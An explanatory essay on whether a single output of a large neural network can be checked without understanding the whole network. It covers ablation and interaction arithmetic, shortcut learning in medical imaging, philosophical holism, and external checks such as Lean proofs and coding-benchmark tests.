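# Checking a single output of a large neural network: methods, and the problem of interdependent parts

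## What it means to check one output

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps come from training, an automatic process that adjusts them on example after example, so no programmer chooses them. A toy network may have nine such numbers, while current language models have anywhere from under a billion to many trillions, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

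People usually use large neural networks one output at a time. A radiologist, for example, has one scan and one suggested diagnosis, and wants to know whether to rely on the diagnosis. Checking the output for one given input is called local verification. It is a smaller task than verifying the network on every possible input. Some hold that even this is hopeless, because the parts of a large network depend so heavily on each other.

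### Neurons, layers and training

The basic part of a network is the neuron, or unit. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one more number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

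Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The kink in the ReLU makes depth useful. Without a nonlinear function between them, two layers collapse algebraically into one, since W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ can be written as W′x + b′, and the same is true of a hundred layers. The kink also means that a neuron can strongly affect the output for one input and have no effect for another.

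Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, which is larger the further the network's output is from the right answer for a training example. It also needs a gradient, which is the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each of the numbers it depends on changes slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every parameter, working backwards through the layers from the output. The training program then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this a very large number of times, without anyone deciding what a particular hidden neuron should represent.

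### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2·h₂

If each input is either 0 or 1, there are four cases.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Logicians call this function exclusive or (XOR). The weights come from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2024), which takes them from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. Jurafsky and Martin also apply a ReLU to the output, which changes the result only when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 2.

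Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron cannot compute XOR. Take a neuron that gives 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. The case (0, 0) requires b ≤ 0. The mixed cases, (1, 0) and (0, 1), require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. So w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b, which is at least zero, and the neuron gives 1 for (1, 1), where it should give 0. The hidden layer solves this by mapping both mixed cases to the same point, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so that a straight line can separate the ones from the zeros.

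The example also shows that the gradient of y with respect to x₁ can be negative at one point and positive at another. At (1, 1), both hidden neurons are active, so a small rise in x₁ raises h₁ and h₂ by that same amount, and y changes at a rate of 1 − 2 = −1. At (0.2, 0.3), h₂ stays at zero, so the rate is +1.

### Language models

A language model takes a text as input and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in an earlier draft of the same textbook. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. That list then passes through a stack of blocks, a dozen in small models and 96 or more in large ones. Each block has two main parts.

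One part is attention. For each position in the text, an attention head computes a weighted sum of information from that position and the ones before it, using weights it calculates from the text. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", a head can bring information about "chicken" and "road" to the position of "it". The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a small network of the kind just described, applied to each position separately. Only attention carries information between positions. Heads and MLP layers add their results to a running total called the residual stream, so a late component works on the sum of many earlier components' results.

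The model uses the final total to compute a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. Strictly speaking, one output of a language model is one set of probabilities for one next token. A paragraph-long answer takes several hundred outputs, with each chosen token added to the input for the next.

### Questions that a check can ask

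"Is this output all right?" can mean several things. The simplest is whether the output is correct, which can be checked without looking inside the network. Anyone with the table for XOR can confirm that y = 0 is right for (1, 1). *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes mathematicians who trained a network to predict one property of knots from others, used it to see which properties mattered, and formed a conjecture. The conjecture could then be settled by proof, regardless of the network's opacity. Correctness is harder to check for diagnoses and photographs. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) notes that image classification has no formal specification, only the label that a person would give.

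One way to check a classifier's decision is to test whether it would survive a small change to the input. The checker defines a region around one image, containing scratched or slightly tilted versions that a person would label the same way. The decision is called safe if every point in the region receives the same class. Safety is therefore a property of one decision, whereas the traditional measure of a classifier, its risk, is the probability of error averaged over all the images it is likely to receive. A safe decision can still be wrong, since the network may misclassify the whole region consistently.

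Someone checking an output may also want to know where it came from. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) distinguishes two kinds of explanation, using the example of a doctor explaining a cancer diagnosis. The doctor can point to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or can say that the symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer. Input attribution is an attempt to give the first kind of explanation by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Explanations of the second kind identify the training examples that produced the output. The usual measure is training-data influence, which is the change in the output that would follow from removing an example and training the network again.

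The remaining thing to check is the computation itself. We can inspect every weight in a network and have a computer repeat every multiplication, but as Duede points out, this does not tell us how the parts work together to produce the output. Besides finding out which internal steps took place, we would also like to know whether they were sound, that is, whether they amount to a good reason for the answer.

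### A correct diagnosis for a bad reason

The answers to these questions can differ widely, as a study of chest X-rays shows. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on scans from two American hospitals. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2 per cent of the scans carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen scan with the disease above a randomly chosen one without it, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A rule that ignored the image and ranked scans by hospital scored 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new scans from the two together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone, 0.733 on the National Institutes of Health's alone, and 0.815 at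 a third institution in Indiana. Much of the 0.931 score evidently came from telling the hospitals apart.

To test that interpretation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored about as well in Indiana (0.732) as at the training hospitals (0.739). When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the other hospital, its score rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

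A network could recognise a hospital by the metal token that radiographers place in the corner of the field to mark left or right, because its style varies from place to place. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to name the hospital. It was right on more than 99.9 per cent of scans from the two main sites, and heatmaps of its activity highlighted the token. But it did not need the token, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital. The heatmaps also do not prove that the pneumonia network used the token, because they show only the activity of the network that named hospitals.

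DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) ran a more direct test in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They copied the design of published COVID-19 detectors, whose training data took all the positive scans from one source and all the negative scans from another. Then they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. Adding the marker style more common among positive scans raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Both effects were significantly larger than those of swapping random patches of the same size. On scans from other hospitals, the detectors lost half their predictive performance. The remaining half may not reflect medical skill either, because some irrelevant cues, such as how the patient was positioned, also differed between sick and healthy patients in the new data. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents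 a tool for editing signs of disease into real X-rays, reports that state-of-the-art diagnostic models may still rely on such shortcuts.

Suppose such a detector receives the scan of a patient who has COVID-19, with the marker in the corner, and returns "positive", chiefly because of the marker. The output is correct, and it may well be robust, since the marker stays legible under a little noise or a change of brightness. But the marker is a piece of metal, and the training examples behind the output are scans that happened to share a source. Every internal step may run exactly as training shaped it, from the marker to the source and from the source to the disease, and the reasoning is still medically worthless. Checks of correctness and robustness would both pass this output. A person could find the fault only by examining which part of the input produced the output, or by examining the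 internal steps, and would also need to know that markers have nothing to do with lungs.

### Two senses of "local"

Most of the literature uses "local" to refer to a single input. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) calls a model locally interpretable when people can understand the reasons for a specific decision, and globally interpretable when they can follow its whole logic. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) extends "local" to a group of nearby inputs and adds that anyone who understands the whole model can explain any single prediction. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), however, compares the two by how much computation they need and allows for cases in which the local explanation is harder to compute.

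But "local" can also refer to one component of the network. The 2021 survey comes close to this sense when it says that work on complex models often settles for understanding them one module at a time. In the XOR network, an explanation that is local to the input (1, 1) follows it through every neuron, giving h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and y = 2 − 2 = 0. An explanation that is local to the component h₂ describes what it does for every input. It stays at zero until x₁ + x₂ passes 1 and then rises with the sum, but knowing this about h₂ isn't enough to determine y.

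Much of the dispute over checking confuses claims about components with claims about single outputs. Someone who has shown that a neuron means nothing by itself may conclude that no single output can be checked, although the evidence was only about components. People also make the reverse mistake when they explain one output well and then assume that a neuron plays the same role on every input.

The disputed claim is that nobody can check a single output of a large neural network without first understanding the network as a whole. The argument for it is that each component's contribution to an output depends on what the other components are doing, so nobody can assess any one contribution by itself.

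## The argument that interdependent parts cannot be checked one output at a time

The disputed claim rests on four premises:

1. Nearly every component takes part in producing every output.
2. What a component contributes to an output depends on what the other components are doing.
3. Checking an output requires knowing what each component contributed to it.
4. Knowing what each component contributed requires understanding the network as a whole.

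The conclusion follows from the last two premises alone. The first two support the fourth. If every part of the network takes part in everything it does, and each part's role depends on the rest, then it seems a person must understand the whole network to understand any of it.

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, comes close to making the strongest version of the argument from interdependence. Zerilli argues that a very large linear model is hard to follow only because human working memory is small, whereas a neural network is opaque in principle because the effects of so many interacting inputs are practically impossible to disentangle. Zerilli connects this to the psychologist David Marr's idea that some phenomena arise from so many simultaneous processes that their interaction is "its own simplest description". If that were true of a network's outputs, no account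 of an output could be shorter than the full calculation. But being opaque in principle is different from being practically impossible to disentangle, and the argument about checking depends on which is true of neural networks.

### Three ways for parts to depend on each other

Researchers often measure what a component contributes by ablating it. They switch it off, or fix it at a neutral value, and see how the output changes. If they ablate two components together, the change may differ from the sum of the two separate changes, and this difference is the interaction between the components.

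In the XOR network from the previous section, the input (1, 1) gives h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and y = h₁ − 2·h₂ = 0. Removing h₁ changes the output to −2, removing h₂ changes it to 2, and removing both leaves it at 0. The two contributions cancel, but their interaction is zero because the separate changes of −2 and +2 add up to the joint change of 0. Cancellation therefore hides contributions without making them inseparable, and someone who ablated both neurons at once would wrongly conclude that the hidden layer contributed nothing.

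Adding another ReLU on the output, as in the textbook version of the network, removes this convenience. The ReLU turns −2 into 0, so ablating h₁ alone changes nothing, ablating h₂ alone raises the output to 2, and ablating both leaves it at 0. The effect of ablating h₁ now depends on whether h₂ is also ablated.

Two parts are redundant when either would be enough without the other. For example, a network can compute max(a, b), the larger of two numbers, as a + ReLU(b − a). If a = b = 1, setting either number to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Someone who ablated only one part at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the output.

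In a conjunction, the output needs both parts. If the output is the product a·b, again with a = b = 1, removing either part reduces it to 0. Each part then seems responsible for the whole output, and the two contributions add up to 2 for an output of 1. The neuron h₂ behaves this way when the two inputs are 0 or 1, since it is active only if both are 1. Language models also contain products, because an attention head multiplies the information it moves by weights that it also calculates from the text.

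| Arrangement | Intact | Without the first part | Without the second part | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation: h₁ − 2·h₂ at (1, 1) | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy: max(1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Conjunction: 1·1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

For redundancy and conjunction, the question "how much of the output is due to a?" has no single answer. In max(1, 1), removing a changes nothing while b is present, but reduces the output to zero once b is gone. Even so, anyone can compute a definite number for every entry in the table. Interdependence rules out a unique division of the output into shares, which is a much smaller limitation than being unable to find out what the parts do.

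### A billion connected parts that separate exactly

Taking part in every output is compatible with being perfectly separable. Consider a linear model with a billion weights:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In a linear model, every weight with a nonzero input contributes to the output. But the i-th term contributes exactly wᵢxᵢ regardless of the other terms, and removing any thousand terms changes the output by exactly their sum. The premise that every part contributes to every output therefore doesn't support the argument by itself. The premise may also be false in ReLU networks. For example, at the input (0, 1), the neuron h₂ outputs zero, so removing it has no effect. We would need to measure how many components matter to a typical output of a large network.

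A person still could not follow a sum of a billion terms, and Søgaard bases a theory of opacity on this. He calls a network "inference-opaque" when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. To find the source of this opacity, he proposes taking a small model that everyone agrees is transparent, adding one property of neural networks to it, and seeing whether it becomes opaque. His transparent models are the decision tree, a nested series of if-then questions, and Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature of the input as separate evidence for or against a class.

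Size makes these models opaque. If a short film review contains four positive words and two negative ones, a reader can accept that the four outweigh the two, and the same is true of eight against four. A long enough review has too many relevant words for anyone to hold in mind, even though Naive Bayes counts each word independently of the others. A decision tree with a million nested questions is also too large to follow.

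The other properties do not by themselves make a model hard to understand. Naive Bayes works with continuous quantities and decision trees are nonlinear, yet small examples of both are easy to understand. Hidden variables with no given meaning are not a problem in small numbers either. Physicists, for example, use mass as shorthand for volume times density. Training on small batches of examples in a particular order makes it hard to say how a model came to have its parameters, but has no bearing on how the finished model computes an output.

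Søgaard discusses interdependence only briefly. He grants that it adds to the complexity of neural networks, and that deeper networks are harder to follow because they contain more interactions, but he replies that models without it also become opaque once they are large enough. He answers the objection that opacity comes from all the properties acting together by saying that he has found no small inference-opaque model in the literature. He offers the "bold empirical hypothesis" that none exist, but doesn't claim to have proved that size is the only source of opacity.

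His example of a transparent decision tree supports him more than he points out. The tree puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other, which is XOR with colour and shape as the inputs. Neither colour nor shape alone gives any information about the class, yet the tree is easy to read. So interaction between inputs is not enough to make an output uncheckable.

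Søgaard's test shows that size is sufficient for opacity, but not that interdependence adds nothing to the opacity of a model that is already large. A computer can rank the contributions in the billion-term sum, and if a few hundred of them dominate, listing those gives a short and accurate account of the output. Where parts are redundant, ranking them by ablating one part at a time would put the decisive ones at the bottom. Large interdependent models are therefore harder to summarise than large linear ones, even if a person could read neither in full.

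### One input fixes the switches

The dependence of components on each other seems easier to handle once the input is fixed. Søgaard compares the ReLU to a simple tax system, in which one rule applies below a threshold and another above it. A tax code with many brackets is complicated, but a person with a known income falls into one bracket, where the tax is a straight-line function of income. He also gives an example with two such rules in a chain. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the result is above 15, the second multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. For a known x, the chain reduces to one of three formulas: x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 for values above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for values above 30.

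A ReLU network of any size works in the same way. For a given input, each hidden neuron is either active or inactive. Record this pattern in a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. A network with one hidden layer then computes

y = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

As long as D stays the same, this multiplies out to a linear formula, y = Ax + c. Further layers add further matrices of ones and zeros, and the product is still linear. At (1, 1) both hidden neurons of the XOR network are active, so

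y = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2 − x₁ − x₂

This gives exactly the right output, 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and splits it into a constant of 2 and a contribution of −1 from each input. The constant comes from the bias inside h₂.

The formula for (1, 1) holds only where x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. Between 0 and 1, the neuron h₂ is inactive and the output is x₁ + x₂. Below 0, both neurons are inactive and the output is 0. Applying the formula to (0.2, 0.3) gives 1.5, but the network outputs 0.5. Applying it to (0, 0) gives 2 instead of 0. A network with n hidden neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons, though many may never occur (here, h₂ cannot be active while h₁ is inactive). In a network with millions of neurons, a slight change to the input may switch some of them on or off and so change the formula.

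Language models don't fit this picture exactly, because attention multiplies computed values together and many models use smooth functions instead of the ReLU. If we fix the attention weights at their values for a particular text, a head's output is linear in the information it moves, but the resulting formula doesn't cover any change that would alter those weights.

Each component's contribution does depend on the others, but this is a much weaker objection when only one input is considered. For that input, the other components have fixed values, which a computer can read. The resulting formula may still be too large for a person to understand, for example if it has a million coefficients.

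### How much a checker has to know

The premise that checking an output requires knowing every component's contribution is false when the only question is whether the output is correct, as with the conjecture about knots in the previous section. Duede explains such cases by distinguishing the context of discovery, in which researchers look for promising ideas, from the context of justification, in which they must show that a claim is true. The knot network's accuracy of about 0.78, compared with 0.25 by chance, belonged to the context of discovery because it gave the mathematicians a reason to look for a connection.

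Duede does not extend this to cases where the output is itself the finding, or the basis of a high-stakes decision. He thinks justifying such an output will usually require access to the network's reasoning. A good record on earlier cases gives some support, but less than most scientific disciplines demand. A diagnosis is usually in this position. A biopsy may show whether it was correct, but the doctor often has to act before one is done.

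Even then, the doctor may not need to know what every component contributed. Despite the view that networks are opaque in principle, Zerilli argues that people can often judge whether an automated decision was justified from an explanation in terms of aims and reasons, like those people give for their own actions, provided that the explanation tracks the system's behaviour. Players already interpret a chess computer's moves by its goal of winning and the legal moves open to it, without looking at its circuits. "The scan shows signs of infection in the lungs" would be a good reason for the COVID-19 detectors in the previous section to return "positive", but swapping the metal side markers changed their predictions, so that explanation would not have tracked their behaviour.

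The remaining premise, that knowing the contributions requires understanding the whole network, confuses using a network with understanding it. A person has to run the rest of the network to find that ablating h₂ at (1, 1) raises the output from 0 to 2, but they do not have to know what the rest is for or how it behaves at (0, 1).

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, do not defend this premise, although they argue that safety calls for an understanding of how a system works as a whole. They accept that some methods are sufficient for explaining particular instances of behaviour. But they hold that explanations of single decisions do not add up to an understanding of the system, and so do not allow anyone to predict what it will do in new situations.

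The argument's main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An explanation that highlighted the label would have correctly identified what mattered in the image, but not why CLIP relied on the writing over the object. Researchers who studied the model more widely found that some of its neurons respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

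The case gives some support to the idea that a check has to look beyond one output. From the apple image alone, a researcher can see only that the neuron's activity was high. To recognise that it responds to writing as well as to objects, they have to compare its activity across many images. But this means studying certain neurons over a range of inputs, which is far less than understanding the whole network.

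Kästner and Crook also describe a case in which researchers acquired this kind of partial knowledge. Olah and colleagues studied how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. They traced this to neurons in five early layers, with about 50,000 parameters in total, and found that they could describe the method in a few English sentences. Simple edge filters combine into lines, and lines into curves. They tested them on artificial images to rule out that the neurons responded only to particular curved objects. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the description, and it responded to the same images in much the same way as the original. Marr worried that an interaction might be its own simplest description, but that was not true of those 50,000 parameters. Whether it is true elsewhere is an open question, and Kästner and Crook think only investigation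 can settle how far a network can be divided into parts that can be understood separately.

### Older versions of the argument

Philosophers of science argued about inseparable parts long before large neural networks existed. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a translation of an early twentieth-century work, the French physicist and philosopher Duhem (1954) held that a physicist can never test a single hypothesis, only a whole group of them. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault measured the speeds and found the reverse. According to Duhem, this showed that at least one assumption behind the prediction was wrong, but not which one. The error could have been the claim that light consists of particles, or an assumption about the forces acting on those particles in water.

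The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the idea from physics to all knowledge, and the combined view is called the Duhem–Quine thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the practical difficulty with two planets. When Uranus deviated from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the theory, rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury also deviated from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

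Applied to networks, the thesis would mean that a wrong output shows that something went wrong among billions of parameters, but not where. That is correct, but the thesis concerns what follows from one failed prediction, and in both cases astronomers eventually located the fault by gathering more evidence. The encyclopedia notes a similar complaint from the philosopher Larry Laudan, who accused those drawing radical conclusions from the thesis of moving from a weak and fairly trivial form of it to a much stronger one.

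Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, applied the argument to computer models. They claim that global climate models are so complex that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to work out which parts are responsible for a model's successes and failures. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasons. A climate model's sub-models, for clouds, oceans, vegetation and so on, act on each other continually while the program runs, so their separation is "fuzzy". Programmers also add kludges, makeshift fixes that improve the model as it stands at the time. Later parts come to rely on earlier ones, including the kludges.

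Tuned simulations are a closer parallel to neural networks than Duhem's physics is, because training in effect tunes the whole network, adjusting each parameter to suit the current values of the others. In *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity*, Lenhard (2018) lists tuning, kludging and the use of simplified sub-models among the practices that erode the separation between a simulation's parts, and considers these practices inevitable to some extent.

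Lenhard and Winsberg's evidence comes from projects that compared many climate models. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1989, was meant to trace the models' strengths and weaknesses to their components, but had only limited success. O'Loughlin replies that we can learn little about any one model from this. The project compared models from 31 groups that differed in many ways at once, and the knowledge of how each had been built was scattered among its developers.

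Scientists working on a single model have been better able to trace errors to their sources. At the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States, a model's surface temperatures were too high after it received new emissions data. The scientists ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the problem mainly to the components that produce clouds. The comparison project also had some success. Gleckler and colleagues found that some of 15 models implied ocean heat flowing the wrong way across much of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected that the simulated clouds were the cause, and when they recalculated the flow using observed cloud effects instead, its direction was correct.

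O'Loughlin also finds Lenhard and Winsberg's standard obscure. They ask for the extent to which each sub-model contributes to an error. A sceptic who was told that clouds were the main cause could always ask whether they were 100 per cent to blame or only 50 per cent, given everything they interact with, so no diagnosis would ever meet the standard. The table of small calculations shows why this demand is unreasonable. In a conjunction there is no correct percentage, yet repairing either part would clearly change the result.

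### Taking a network apart

The strongest objection to the argument about networks comes from Duhem's own comparison of a watchmaker and a doctor. A watchmaker can take the wheels out of a stopped watch and examine them one by one, but a doctor cannot dissect the patient and has to infer the seat of the illness from symptoms that affect the whole body. Duhem thought a physicist with a faulty theory was like the doctor. Someone studying a neural network is much more like the watchmaker because, as Kästner and Crook point out, researchers know all of its connection weights, can perform any experiment they can think of on any part, and can observe all the consequences. Duhem's example of an experiment with simple logic, in which a physiologist cuts one root of a spinal nerve to see whether movement is lost while sensation remains, is itself a kind of ablation.

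Researchers use this freedom routinely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how they infer an internal component's role by intervening on it and observing the effect on the model's behaviour. Besides ablation, they use patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input, much as Gleckler and colleagues replaced simulated clouds with observed ones.

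Holism still matters when interpreting these experiments. Ablating h₁ at (1, 1) leaves the network with h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, a combination that no input can produce, since h₁ always exceeds h₂ by 1 when h₂ is active. The resulting output of −2 describes the damaged network, and using it to explain the intact one requires a further assumption. The choice of parts is also an assumption. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, and suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. If they are right, a demand to know what "each component" contributed is incomplete unless it specifies the components.

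The argument supports only a weaker claim, that interdependence makes a check more work and limits how far its findings apply to other inputs. The extra work comes from testing combinations of components. Among 1,000 components there are 1,000 single ablations to try, 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples, and redundancy among three parts shows up only when all three are removed. Researchers can often avoid most of these trials by using what they know of the network's structure, though for some questions no known method avoids this growth in the worst case. The effect of an ablation can also depend on the input. For example, ablating h₂ makes a correct output wrong at (1, 1) but changes nothing at (0, 1). Both results are exact, but neither could have been predicted from the other without knowing how h₂ responds to the inputs.

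## Testing an output from the outside

Checking whether an answer is correct doesn't require knowing how the network's parts work, and it can be much easier than finding the answer. If a network gives 89 and 97 as the factors of 8,633, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. One multiplication is still enough to check two factors of a much larger number, even when finding them took enormous effort.

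### Proofs that a computer can check

The strictest checks of this sort are in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks each proof, starting from a few logical axioms. Only the kernel has to be reliable, even if the source of the proof is opaque. Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this design in their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

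In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A day after the announcement, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

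Without such a check, mistakes are easier to miss. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* describes how OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and is mainly worried about the ones without a Lean proof.

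The kernel can contain errors too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid and relied on a bug in the kernel, as the developers explain in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They fixed the bug an hour after it was reported. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to get any statement accepted as a theorem. A separately written checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Running several checkers therefore protects well against accidental errors, but less well against a proof designed to fool them all.

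### When the check and the claim differ

Even a perfect kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is the one people care about. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. An expert has to compare the formal statement with the mathematical claim. The maintainers of Lean's mathematics library have already done this for several famous problems and published correct formal statements.

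A proof written in ordinary language can also differ from its Lean counterpart. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a faulty proof and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The theorem states that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this product equals −1, while p(x) equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof established the theorem, but someone who took it as a check of the original proof would have accepted a faulty one.

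Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. The mismatch is probably not fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But mathematicians cannot rely on the Lean check if they want to use the paper's intermediate results.

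Bastounis and colleagues also show that translating mathematical text faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so none can translate every text faithfully. Experts can still compare one paper with its Lean code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

### Running the code

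Tests of computer code try only a limited number of cases, unlike a proof, which covers every case of a theorem. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a fault and must fix the code. The change passes if certain tests that used to fail now succeed and others that used to succeed still do.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of the problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8 per cent they checked for functions that the description had not asked for. One set of tests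 imported a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

The audit covered only problems that were difficult for a model, so the faulty share of the whole set is probably lower than 59.4 per cent. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16 per cent of the set would be faulty.

Tests can be too lenient as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set, are broken. For 9.4 per cent, the human reviewers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. A failed test is therefore a reason to inspect both the code and the test, and a passed test shows only that the code works in the cases tried.

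The 2026 audit also found that the models had seen some of the problems in training and could reproduce parts of the official solutions word for word. The scores are therefore a poor measure of programming skill. But a memorised solution is no less correct than an original one, so the source of an answer matters much less for deciding whether to use it than for predicting what the model will do next.

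### Checking an argument step by step

Most written arguments have no formal version that a computer can run, but a person or another model can still go through them step by step. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws an argument as a graph, with an arrow from each premise to every step that uses it. The graph must have no loops, since a loop would make the argument circular. A language model then checks each step after checking its premises. A step passes only if all its premises have passed and it follows from them.

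The faulty proof about p(x) shows why both conditions are necessary. It has four steps:

1. The roots of p(x) are −1, which counts twice, and 1, which counts once.
2. So p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)².
3. When x is at least −1, neither factor is negative.
4. So p(x) is not negative.

The first step is false because the double root is 1, and the third is false because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. But the second step follows from the first, the fourth follows from the second and third, and the conclusion is true, so someone who checked only the inferences or only the conclusion would miss both mistakes. The method of Fang and colleagues typically stops at the earliest failure, here the first step, so the mistake in the third would be found only after someone repaired the first and checked again.

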